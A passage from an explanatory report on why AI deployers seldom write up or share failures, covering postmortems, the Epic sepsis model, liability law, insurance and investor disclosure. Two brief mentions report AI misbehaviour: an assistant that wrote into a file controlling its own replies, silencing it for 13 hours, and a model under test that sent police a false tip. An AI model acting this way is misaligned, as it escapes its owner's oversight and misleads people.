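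Writing postmortems is also becoming faster. Wu says that one person could not have written 22 full postmortems in eight weeks without the help of an AI system. Wu still had to insist on a complete account of the causes before any fix, because Claude would otherwise jump from a symptom to a plausible repair. Even so, lack of time is a weaker excuse for not writing up failures than it was in 2022.

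Engineers could probably write down most of what they know about failures, but they mostly lack the time or a reward for doing it. The main exception is their ability to notice that something is wrong, which is hard to put into words. Making failures easier to write up won't help where lawyers have advised staff not to create a record.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe response to infection in which a patient's organs start to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want early warnings. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of patient-record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

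Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Guessing would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published their own test of the model, based on 38,455 stays at the university's hospital in 2018 and 2019. They found an AUC of only 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model caught 843 of these cases (33%) and missed the other 1,709. It raised an alert in 6,971 stays, only 12% of which involved sepsis.

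Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and hospitals and departments bill differently. It had also treated the moment a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, as the start of sepsis. A model built this way learns to predict the cases that doctors recognise, at about the time they recognise them. The Michigan team used a different definition and ignored scores that came after a doctor had already acted. Singh disagreed with Epic about what to measure, but did not accuse it of calculating incorrectly.

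Staff on a ward would find this failure hard to see. If an alert appears an hour after a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, it looks correct. A false alarm looks like caution. A missed case produces no alert, and a busy doctor has little reason to wonder why. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) describes a later Michigan study of 77,000 adults, which found that the model could identify high-risk patients 87% of the time if predictions from every stage of the stay counted. The researchers warned that it might be picking up doctors' own suspicions.

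The evidence was available, though. For the later study, the researchers only had to extract scores that the model had already produced and compare them with what happened to the patients. Any hospital running the model had similar data, but many probably lacked a team with the time and skill to choose a sound definition of sepsis and do the analysis.

Many hospitals say they check their models. MedTech Dive, a trade news site, reported that 61% of US hospitals that used predictive models in 2023 evaluated them, according to a national survey. The figure rises to 80% for 2023 and 82% for 2024 if it includes hospitals that checked only a few of their models. In 2024, 79% monitored or re-evaluated at least some models after putting them into use, but only 58% did so for all or most of them. At another 18%, the person answering didn't know whether the hospital did this, although that person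 was typically the chief information officer.

If these answers are even roughly right, hundreds of hospitals have some evidence about how their models perform, but very little of it is public. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* could combine only three studies of the original sepsis model, one of which covered nine hospitals. Some hospitals may have told each other what they found through confidential reporting schemes, and some "evaluations" may have been only a glance at a dashboard. Still, hospitals seem to have measured far more than they published, so the claim that the knowledge never existed doesn't fit this case well.

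The few published results seem to have done some good. In 2022 Epic released a second version that addressed several of the researchers' criticisms. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model at the same systems. But with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 74% to 87% of the patients it flagged still did not have sepsis.

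Publication did not reach or persuade everyone. According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025, but more than 100 healthcare organisations were still running the old one.

### Which lessons transfer

Sharing would be pointless if deployments differed too much for anyone to use another team's lessons. There is some evidence for this, since most of the bugs that engineers described to Shankar and colleagues seemed unique. For example, one team had forgotten to remove apostrophes from its text, and another had lost half the values in one field.

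The sepsis results also varied widely. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis* puts the original model's average AUC at 0.65, but the results differed far more than chance would explain. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites a range from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. To catch 60% of cases with the second version, Michigan had to raise alerts at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set the threshold at 37. Michigan would have missed more patients if it had used Emory's threshold, and Emory's staff would have had many more alerts with Michigan's.

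Even a single hospital can report very different figures depending on how it counts predictions. At Emory, the AUC was 0.90 when each patient visit counted once, but 0.76 when every prediction during the visit counted separately. Another hospital that received the number without the method could easily misread it. A written result that only its authors can interpret is the third kind of missing knowledge.

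An explanation of why a model fails is more useful to other hospitals than a performance figure from one site. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study that compared nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient visits. The original model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses, possibly because sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick patients. This gives cancer hospitals a reason to distrust the model even if they have never tested it.

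Wu's first draft of a catalogue of failures listed them by location, meaning the job or file that had failed. Wu threw it away because the same mechanism kept turning up in unrelated places, and a list of files did not help predict where it would appear next. Grouping the failures by mechanism took more work but made the catalogue more useful to people who have never seen Wu's files. Shankar and colleagues likewise found that bugs often had similar symptoms, such as a large drop in accuracy immediately after release, although their causes were usually unique. Engineers tended to track down the cause in the same way, by comparing results for different groups of customers or data.

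The table separates what another deployer could use from what it probably could not.

| Failure | Likely to be useful elsewhere | Probably only local |
|---|---|---|
| Short refunds at the furniture retailer | Check refunds on split payments against the accounts | The patch to the retailer's order software |
| The invented platform crisis | Keep error messages out of the text that a model summarises | The change to one logging function |
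| Wu's assistant wrote a note in a file that controlled its own replies, and its owner received nothing for 13 hours | Stop agents from writing to files that control them | The name of the file |
| Late alerts from the original sepsis model | Check whether alerts come before or after doctors act | Michigan's AUC of 0.63 |
| Different alert thresholds for the new sepsis model | Set the threshold using the hospital's own patients | Scores of 14 or 37 |

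The boundary depends on who receives the lesson, since a shop with the same order software could use even the retailer's patch.

The mechanism behind a failure can also stop applying when the system changes. Wong and colleagues counted only the scores the new sepsis model gave before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, to check whether it was just reflecting their suspicions. Its AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03, so the model was giving doctors information they did not already have. Michigan's 2021 findings gave hospitals good reason to ask for this test, but a hospital that rejected the new version because of them would have misjudged it.

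## Liability: when a failure report becomes evidence

Some deployers notice a failure, understand it and could easily write it up, but their lawyers advise them not to. Anyone who later sues could use the company's own account against it. The argument that this keeps deployers silent has five steps:

1. A candid postmortem describes the harm, its cause and when staff learned of it.
2. A court can order the company to hand it over.
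3. Writing one therefore raises the amount the company can expect to lose in court.
4. To prevent this, lawyers limit what staff write and who reads it.
5. That leaves the company with little it can share.

Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that the details engineers need from a postmortem to prevent the next failure could also help anyone suing, investigating or prosecuting the company to show how early it knew about the problem. Dates alone can draw criticism. In July 2026 an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, and they criticised the delay.

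The rest of the argument depends on what courts protect, how often people sue and how lawyers respond.

### McGregor's explanation

McGregor attributes companies' reluctance to contribute to the AI Incident Database to tort law, which lets injured people claim damages. Plaintiffs have to prove harm, and a catalogue of harmful incidents could give them evidence. The companies that understand AI failures best therefore have the most reason not to document them.

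Many companies keep what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and notes on flaws in a model. These serve some of the purposes of incident reports without mentioning harm or incidents. The milder label probably gives little legal protection, because a court can demand a bug report as easily as an incident report.

McGregor thinks the risk is growing, and cites a March 2026 trial in which a jury found Meta and Google liable over social media addiction. About 2,000 similar suits were waiting for the outcome. One jury's verdict doesn't bind other courts, but McGregor expects courts to treat AI systems as products that can be defective too. That would mean more lawsuits, but it wouldn't show that companies with written incident records lose more of them.

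McGregor proposes that companies collect incidents internally and have in-house lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. The furniture retailer's lawyers might read about the short refunds and send the engineers one line: "Refunds on split payments must match the customer's account." The engineers would learn what to fix without a document listing 400 underpaid customers, but they would lack the details they need to judge whether the requirement covers the whole problem.

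### What a court can demand

During the discovery stage of a lawsuit, each side can demand the other's relevant documents. In the United States, these include emails, tickets and chat messages as well as formal reports. The engineer's note about the gift-card patch would qualify, and its date would show when the retailer knew about the failure.

Two rules let a company withhold some documents. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, including those with outside experts who help the lawyer give it. Work-product protection covers material that lawyers and their consultants prepare because they reasonably expect a lawsuit. Neither rule protects the underlying facts, so a plaintiff who can't get the retailer's report can still ask for the refund logs and hire an expert to analyse them.

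*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) reviews how US courts apply these rules after cyberattacks. The best-known case began in 2019, when an intruder stole the personal data of 100 million Capital One customers. The bank hired a law firm the day after it discovered the theft, and they brought in Mandiant, a security company, to investigate under the law firm's direction. Mandiant's report included a timeline, an analysis of which defences had failed and a list of repairs. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give the report to the customers who were suing, because the bank had not shown that it would have been much different if no lawsuits had been expected. The bank had also retained Mandiant before the theft and circulated the report widely.

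The features that make a report useful to engineers also make it harder to protect:

| Useful feature | How US courts tend to treat it |
|---|---|
| Engineers can read it | Wide circulation suggests a business purpose. Dozens of Capital One's technical employees received the report. |
| It explains the technical cause | Courts are less likely to protect a report that is mainly technical and factual. |
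| It recommends repairs | Some courts conclude that the company wanted engineering advice, but others have protected such reports. |
| Staff produce one routinely | Courts usually regard regular checks as ordinary business. |
| Other companies can read it | Sharing it can waive the privilege. |

Routine checks have the least protection. After a breach in 2015, the health insurer Premera Blue Cross tried to withhold its technology audits from 2013 and 2014. The court refused because such audits were a regular part of Premera's business. A court would probably also refuse to protect a deployer's monthly accuracy checks, or postmortems that engineers write after every failure.

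Waiver means losing legal protection for a document by sharing it. If the retailer's lawyers commission a privileged report on the refunds and the retailer emails it to another shop, a customer who sues can argue that the report is no longer confidential. Work-product protection is harder to lose and may survive unless the document goes to an opponent. There is also an exception for parties with a common interest, but Schwarcz and colleagues found that no court had directly decided whether it covers a company and its cyber insurer, who would both pay if a lawsuit succeeded. Two competing shops would probably have a weaker claim to the exception.

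### How lawyers changed cyber investigations

The closest evidence on how lawyers influence AI postmortems comes from a study of cybersecurity, since no comparable study of AI exists. Between 2020 and 2022, Schwarcz and colleagues held 69 video interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. They took notes because recording made people uncomfortable, and later asked participants to check a summary of the findings.

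None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to produce a final written report. About half routinely told them not to write one. One investigator estimated lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. One lawyer said about three-quarters of investigations had produced a written report before the Capital One ruling, and at least three-quarters now did not.

Lawyers also shaped the reports they did allow. One asked for "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who didn't want the report to call a particular server vulnerable. Several lawyers were less likely to request a report if the company's security had been very poor, so the written record is skewed towards companies that had done most things right.

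This made it harder for the companies themselves to learn. Investigators often had to give their advice by phone or through a lawyer, and some complained that it arrived garbled. One said it was impossible to read out 7,000 internet addresses that a client needed to block or allow. When employees left, they took what they remembered with them, and the technical staff who remained had no document to support a request for a bigger security budget.

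Outsiders learned even less. Insurers almost never received written material from investigators, even though they often paid for the investigation. Business partners typically got brief oral updates that covered only facts. Lawyers treated regulators differently depending on how much power each regulator had over the client. One lawyer always complied with requests from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, because clients couldn't risk damaging that relationship.

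These interviews are good evidence that some lawyers suppress reports on purpose, but they can't show how common this is. They did not include companies' own general counsel, and many of the lawyers interviewed specialised in responding to breaches. Cyberattacks also differ from most AI failures. A company under attack often hires outside investigators, whom a lawyer can direct from the start, while a deployer's own engineers may have discussed a wrong refund on Slack for a week before any lawyer hears about it.

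The study also contains evidence against the liability argument. Risk assessments and security tests done before an attack get very little protection from discovery, yet most interviewees thought this rarely discouraged companies from doing them. They believed preventing attacks was worth the small risk of a document turning up in court. Some lawyers toned the results down, and one had asked for a particularly bad assessment to stay in draft. Routine monitoring is closer to these tests than to an investigation after a breach, so a deployer's lawyers may be more likely to soften the wording of what staff write than to stop them from writing anything.

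### When a record helps the defence

A report is costly in court only if somebody sues, gets hold of it and does better because of it. As a rough formula:

expected cost of a report = chance of a lawsuit × chance the plaintiff gets the report × extra damages

As an invented example, suppose a customer who was refunded too little has a 1 in 1,000 chance of suing and a 1 in 5 chance of then getting the failure report, which would add $100,000 to the damages. The report's expected cost is $20. For a serious injury, if both chances are 1 in 2 and the report would add $500,000, its expected cost is $125,000. Fear of liability is a reasonable explanation for silence about the injury, but not about the refund, unless hundreds of customers are likely to sue together.

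Schwarcz and colleagues cite studies showing that the vast majority of cyber incidents never lead to a lawsuit. Relatively few of the lawsuits that do follow reach discovery. They conclude that lawyers often overvalue secrecy, and suggest that this may help specialised law firms keep control of investigations. AI lawsuits could be more frequent, as McGregor expects, but lawyers' caution is not a reliable measure of the legal risk.

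A report can also help the company. Suppose a hospital checks its sepsis model in March and finds that it misses two-thirds of cases. In June the model misses a patient, who dies. The report would be very damaging if the hospital had done nothing since March, but it may be the hospital's best evidence that it acted carefully if it had lowered the alert threshold and warned staff. Deliberately not checking is not a safe defence, because in a negligence case the court considers what a reasonable organisation would have known. The family can argue that a careful hospital would have checked, and most US hospitals that use predictive models say they evaluate at least some of them.

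The most damaging record is one of a known problem that nobody fixed. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues about keeping investigators' recommendations out of their reports. If a report listed nine repairs and the client made only three, a plaintiff could later blame another incident on one of the six not made. Another lawyer always wanted recommendations in writing, because a judge might see their absence as an obvious attempt to hide information. McGregor tells company lawyers that a company needs incident data to support a claim that its products are becoming safer.

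US law gives some protection to companies that fix a problem. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars a plaintiff from using a later repair as proof of negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. If the retailer patches its refund software in June, a customer who lost money in May can't cite the patch as proof that the retailer was careless.

The rule still lets a plaintiff use the repair for other purposes, such as showing that it was possible if the retailer denies this. It restricts only what the plaintiff can present as evidence, not what the retailer must hand over in discovery. Several federal appeals courts have also declined to extend the rule to the investigation that preceded a repair, so it may not keep out a postmortem. The rule also doesn't cover customers who lose money after the patch, so they can use the patch to show that the retailer already knew about the problem.

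### Air Canada's chatbot

A deployer can't avoid liability by blaming its AI system, at least according to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's website chatbot told Moffatt that customers could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Moffatt bought two flights on that basis, but the airline refused to refund the difference because its actual policy did not allow applications after travel.

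Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ruled that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The case partly supports the fear of written admissions. In February 2023, an Air Canada employee told Moffatt by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The email became evidence, and the tribunal mentioned it in its decision. But the email probably made little difference, because Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, which the airline's own web page contradicted.

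Missing evidence hurt Air Canada more. The airline gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and its contract defence failed because it did not supply a copy of the terms it relied on. It also gave no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so the tribunal inferred that such evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure of C$380 per flight. A record of regular checks on the chatbot's answers might have helped Air Canada argue that it had taken reasonable care.

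A company can still sometimes protect itself by not writing a report. Courts can punish it for withholding or destroying relevant documents, but it generally has no duty to write a postmortem just for a future plaintiff to read. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that when a lawsuit was likely, it was easier to be able to say that no report existed.

### The EU's new product liability rules

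The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. According to the law firm Covington (2025), it extends liability to AI and other software and lets people claim for psychological harm and for property damage of any amount.

The directive covers only some kinds of harm. It compensates individuals rather than companies, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), from a French AI news site, explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses. The directive would not have helped the furniture retailer's customers or Moffatt, because they lost only money. A hospital that merely uses a licensed scan reader would not normally count as its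 manufacturer. The new rules therefore apply more directly to providers than to deployers.

The directive applies to products put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, but each country must first write it into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), another law firm's guide, reports that with less than four months to go, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no publicly known progress. Where a country is late, people suing a private company there generally can't rely on the directive itself.

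The directive's rules on evidence could affect incident reporting more than its wider definition of a product. Many European countries have had much narrower discovery than the United States. Under the directive, a person with a plausible claim can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence. Reed Smith notes that the court can also require the defendant to present that evidence in an understandable form, which may mean compiling new material instead of handing over existing files. If the defendant fails to disclose what the court has ordered, the court presumes that the product was defective.

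A court can presume that a defect existed, or that it caused the harm, if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. The company would then need its own evidence to rebut the presumption, so refusing to keep good records could weaken its defense.

Since claimants don't have to prove carelessness, when staff learned of a fault matters less than it would in a negligence case. But in most countries a manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time of release was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. This would be harder to prove if a deployer had already published a report of the same fault in a similar system, so some providers might prefer their customers not to publish.

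The directive also creates a problem for McGregor's proposal. Reed Smith warns that communications with in-house lawyers are not privileged in many EU countries. A company that relied on its own lawyers to turn incidents into requirements might have to disclose the lawyers' notes in a European case.

Deployers may eventually face similar demands. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order both providers and deployers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the case for a new law. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers are split over whether to bring separate rules back.

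### What insurance policies discourage

Companies sometimes worry that they will lose their insurance if they admit a mistake. Under the standard US general liability policy, a company that voluntarily makes a payment or takes on an obligation without the insurer's consent does so at its own expense. Many British liability policies go further and forbid admissions of fault without consent. These terms give the retailer a reason to call its insurer before promising to repay 400 customers, but a much weaker reason not to tell another shop how the software miscalculated a refund.

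Some lawyers told Schwarcz and colleagues that they kept documents from insurers because they feared the insurer would refuse to pay or raise the premium. A detailed report could, for instance, reveal that a company had misdescribed its security when it applied for cover. But staying silent can also be risky, because standard US policies require a company to notify the insurer of an accident that may lead to a claim. One cyber insurer held discussions with clients after paying their claims, hoping they would then speak freely. Many still did not, so the insurer declined to renew some policies.

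### Silence towards the public and towards peers

Liability is a good explanation for why companies don't publish full accounts of failures that seriously hurt people. Publication would give the injured person's lawyer evidence that they would otherwise have to seek through discovery, and might alert other victims who didn't know that an AI system was involved. The explanation is weaker for near misses and trivial losses, since there is little or nothing to sue over. But after a later accident, a plaintiff could use a near-miss report to show that the company had known about the danger.

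The legal risk of telling other companies about a failure depends largely on what the deployer shares. Sending another company a privileged report could waive the privilege, and a court could demand the recipient's copy. Describing how a failure works, without mentioning customers, dates or losses, carries much less risk. Breached companies already give their business partners oral updates, and some contracts require them to.

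Lawyers can be wary of sharing even technical details of an attack. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that opposing lawyers had refused to share "indicators of compromise", the traces that would help other companies recognise the same attack, and called the refusal a detriment to the entire community. In such cases, fear of liability does help explain why companies don't share information with each other, although the lawyers may be overestimating the risk.

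The furniture retailer could tell other shops to check refunds on split payments against their accounts. Its lawyers might give its engineers the same instruction under McGregor's plan. The retailer could share this without naming a victim, admitting fault or revealing a date. If it still won't, its reasons are probably commercial.

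## Reputation: what companies tell investors and customers

Even when the legal risk is small, the furniture retailer may refuse to warn other shops about the short refunds, because the warning could reach its own customers. People who hear that the assistant refunded 400 shoppers too little might shop elsewhere, and investors might wonder what else has gone wrong.

Economists have long had a reason to doubt the seemingly obvious explanation that companies keep quiet to protect their reputation. If customers assume the worst about a company that says nothing, silence damages its reputation too.

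### When silence gives a company away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published separate papers showing that, under certain conditions, a company can't gain by hiding bad news. Suppose five shops use AI assistants that make 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 refund errors per 10,000 conversations. Each shop knows its own rate and can publish it at no cost, and none can lie.

If all five shops stay silent, customers assume each has the average rate, 20. The shops with rates of 0 and 10 would look better if they published, so they do. The average among the silent shops is now 30, so the shop with a rate of 20 publishes. That raises the silent average to 35, and the shop with a rate of 30 publishes too. Customers can then work out that the last silent shop has a rate of 40. Economists call this process unravelling.

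Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this process can stop early if customers don't know whether a company has anything to disclose. Suppose there are ten shops, two at each rate, and one of each pair has never measured its errors. The five shops that haven't measured can't publish anything, and their average rate is 20. If the shops that measured rates of 30 and 40 also stay silent, the average among the seven silent shops is (5 × 20 + 30 + 40) ÷ 7, or about 24. Customers therefore assume a silent shop has a rate of 24, so the shop that measured 30 looks better if it stays silent, while the one that measured 20 looks better if it publishes. The two shops that measured the highest rates can stay silent because customers can't distinguish them from shops that never measured.

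The table repeats the calculation for different shares of informed shops.

| Shops that have measured their errors | Informed shops that stay silent | Rate customers assume for a silent shop |
|---|---|---|
| All | Only those with a rate of 40, and customers know it | 40 |
| 90% | Those with 40 | 33 |
| 50% | Those with 30 or 40 | 24 |

Many organisations that use AI don't know how often it fails. HiddenLayer (2026), a company that sells AI security, surveyed 250 IT and security leaders and found that 31% did not know whether their organisation had suffered an AI security breach in the past year. Some respondents to the national hospital survey also didn't know whether their hospital monitored its predictive models. So a hospital that shares no results isn't necessarily hiding poor ones.

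Dye's model also suggests that advertising an audit of every refund would make the retailer's silence look worse, because customers would expect it to have results. A company that worries about its reputation may therefore prefer not to say how closely it monitors its AI.

The original argument also depends on customers paying attention to what companies publish and being able to compare it, which is often not the case for AI systems. At Emory, the same sepsis model looked better or worse depending on how researchers counted its predictions. A hospital that published the less flattering figure could therefore look worse than an identical hospital that published the other.

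Investors increasingly use AI to read what companies publish, which may make it even easier for companies to hide bad news. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* presents a model in which the AI sometimes invents information about a company. In the model, these inventions make companies that withhold bad news harder to spot. They also make investors trust mildly good news less, so companies gain less from publishing it.

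### What listed companies tell investors

Disclosure to investors is easier to study than disclosure to customers. Companies listed on US stock exchanges must file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and can face penalties for misleading statements. The main filings are an annual report (Form 10-K), quarterly reports (10-Q) and reports on important events in between (8-K).

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 30,000 annual filings and found that the share of companies mentioning AI among their risks rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. A quarter of all companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business, so for many of them AI was not central to what they sold.

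In 2025, 72% of the large US companies in the S&P 500 named AI as a material risk, according to *A whopping 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI* (Vien, 2025). Their most common worry was reputation, which 38% cited, the National Law Review reported. Companies are therefore quite willing to say that an AI failure could embarrass them, but much less willing to report an actual failure.

*The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) matched 307 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database to 21 US-listed companies. It then looked for each incident in the 10-K, 10-Q and 8-K forms that the company filed over the next 12 months. The table shows the results, with invented examples of what the furniture retailer might have written if it were listed.

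| Most specific thing in the filings | Incidents | What the retailer might have written |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | "Our assistant underpaid about 400 refunds in the second quarter." |
| Only a lawsuit, investigation or other legal result | 3 | "Some customers have brought claims over refunds." |
| Only a general warning about the technology or type of harm | 278 | "Our chatbots may give customers wrong information." |
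| Nothing related | 22 | Nothing |

So at most seven incidents, or 2.3%, received any substantive disclosure. Only 84 of the 278 general warnings matched both the technology and the kind of harm.

The classifications in the second row of the table are uncertain. A second coder disagreed with all three, and after a review the researchers moved one of the incidents to the first row, which left the total at seven. They also read all the relevant filings for 40 of the other incidents in full and found no disclosures that their search had missed.

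The results apply mainly to big technology companies. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounted for 238 of the 307 incidents, and in most cases the same company had both developed and deployed the system. Only 14 incidents involved a company that was purely a deployer, meaning it operated the system or decided to use it, as most banks, hospitals and shops do. Under the revised classifications, filings specifically mentioned two of those 14.

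The disclosure rate for companies that were only deployers was 14% (2 of 14), about ten times the rate for companies that were both developer and deployer (3 of 222). But with so few cases, the true rate for deployers could be anywhere from about 2% to 43%. Chincholikar and Chawla found that reclassifying a single incident could make the apparent difference statistically insignificant. The headline figure of 2.3% therefore can't be used to estimate how often a typical deployer tells investors about a failure.

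### Warnings before the event

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a company involved in an AI incident had ever warned investors about that type of risk. The study combined three public databases and used language models to sort incidents and filings into the same 24 risk types. For 1,901 incidents, it could compare filings from before and after the event.

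In half of these cases (950), the company did not name the type of risk either beforehand or in its next periodic filing. In 845, it named the risk both before and after, and in 99 it added the risk only afterwards. Companies themselves reported 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%.

Coverage depended heavily on who was likely to bear the consequences. Companies named the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as false information, unreliable performance and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation or the concentration of power. For example, in November 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Alphabet's filings already covered that kind of risk. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, which neither filing covered.

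A company that warns of many risks will cover many incidents by chance. To check for this, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents in the same year. In the real data, 62% of system failures matched a risk that the company had disclosed beforehand. After the shuffle, 54% still did, so most of this coverage doesn't show that companies foresaw the failures. Chance can't explain the result for social harms, where 1% matched in the real data and 29% matched after the shuffle.

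The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in the company's warnings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies warned of more types of risk, but they seldom said publicly what they had learned from particular incidents. In 378 of the 845 cases with a warning both before and after the incident, the company left the passage unchanged, and in another 368 its edits added nothing about the risk. Tesla was an exception in July 2022, when it revised a warning after a fatal crash and named its Full Self-Driving feature.

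Deployers warned investors less often than providers did. Companies had disclosed the type of risk in advance for 58% of incidents involving systems they provided, compared with 24% for systems they only deployed. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about product defects, which may not cover problems specific to AI. Two deployers in Chincholikar and Chawla's sample did report their failures, which is consistent with this finding because a company can fail to foresee a risk and still report it once it has cost a lot of money.

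British annual reports contain even less about actual failures. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a language model to search 9,821 reports from 1,362 listed companies, published between 2020 and early 2026. The model flagged passages about past harm from AI in seven reports, but the researchers read the passages and found real incidents in only four. In 2025, 41.2% of reports mentioned AI as a risk, but only 4.3% described a specific mechanism and concrete measures to control it.

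The search may have missed some incidents. It covered only passages containing AI-related terms, so it would have missed a company that blamed "a pricing error" without mentioning AI. The researchers also tested the model on a sample that contained no genuine reports of harm, so they couldn't measure how many the model would miss.

### Too small for investors to care about

There is a simple rival to the reputation argument. Companies may leave incidents out of their filings because the incidents don't matter to investors.

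US securities law mainly requires companies to disclose material information. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. If the retailer underpaid 400 customers by $12 each, it owes them $4,800, and hardly any investor in a listed company would care about that amount. For uncertain events, courts consider both how likely they are and how large they would be. A one-in-ten chance of a $20 million fine might be material for a small retailer but not for Alphabet.

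The seven disclosures that Chincholikar and Chawla found fit this explanation. Zillow, a property company, reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring charge connected with Cruise, its robotaxi company. Most of the others involved lawsuits or official investigations. Companies specifically disclosed none of the sample's 70 incidents of misinformation or harmful content and none of its 57 errors by generative AI.

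Materiality could also explain why companies weren't clearly more likely to disclose severe incidents than limited ones, since an accident can ruin someone's life without affecting a huge company's profits. But companies disclosed only two of the 42 severe incidents and four of the 215 limited ones, so few that the researchers would probably have missed even a threefold difference in disclosure rates.

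The incidents in both US studies came from public databases, so journalists had usually covered them already. This further weakens the reputation argument, because leaving a well-known failure out of a 10-K doesn't hide it from customers. A company might still avoid repeating the story to protect its reputation, but that is a much weaker motive than wanting to keep a secret.

Materiality doesn't explain everything. *AI and Operational Losses* (McLemore and Mihov, 2025) studied large US banking groups using confidential data they had given to supervisors. Groups that invested more in AI had higher operational losses for their size, driven by external fraud, problems with clients and system failures. Some of the losses were severe. The study measured investment by counting staff with AI skills, so it can't show that an AI system caused any particular loss. Still, banks give supervisors detailed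 loss records that the public doesn't see.

Companies can also get into trouble for describing something that has already happened as hypothetical. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $100 million after the SEC accused it of presenting the misuse of user data as only a possible risk when it knew the misuse had occurred. Allmendinger and colleagues cite this and similar cases as a reason to keep disclosing a risk after an incident, but they don't claim that the companies in their sample broke the law.

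*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) calls for the SEC to define which AI incidents are material. Its examples include major outages, systematic model failures and errors that require a company to compensate many customers. The SEC has so far declined to write AI-specific rules.

The filing studies show that companies rarely identify even public incidents to investors, and that they warn about some kinds of harm far more than others. Researchers can't tell from these studies whether an incident cost the company nothing or the company kept the cost quiet. They also can't learn anything about failures that never became public, which deployers have the most reason to hide. To do so, they would need to see what the company knew and how much it expected the failure to cost.

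### What bad news does to share prices

Researchers test whether investors care about AI failures by using event studies to see whether share prices react to them. They estimate how a share would have moved with the rest of the market over a few days and compare that with how it actually moved. The difference is called the abnormal return.

*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that they reduced the companies' value. Small companies lost more than large ones, and recent failures did more damage than older ones. Problems with accuracy hurt share prices most, followed by safety, privacy and fairness. This order roughly matches US filings, in which companies warn more about unreliable systems than about discrimination.

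*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) found an average abnormal loss of 21% in a sample of five firms. A loss that large would give a bank a strong reason to keep quiet, but in a sample this small, one firm could account for most of the average. If one lost 85% of its value and the other four lost 5% each, the average would also be 21%. Firms with AI incidents also had weaker cash flows and a higher risk of bankruptcy, so some may have been in trouble anyway.

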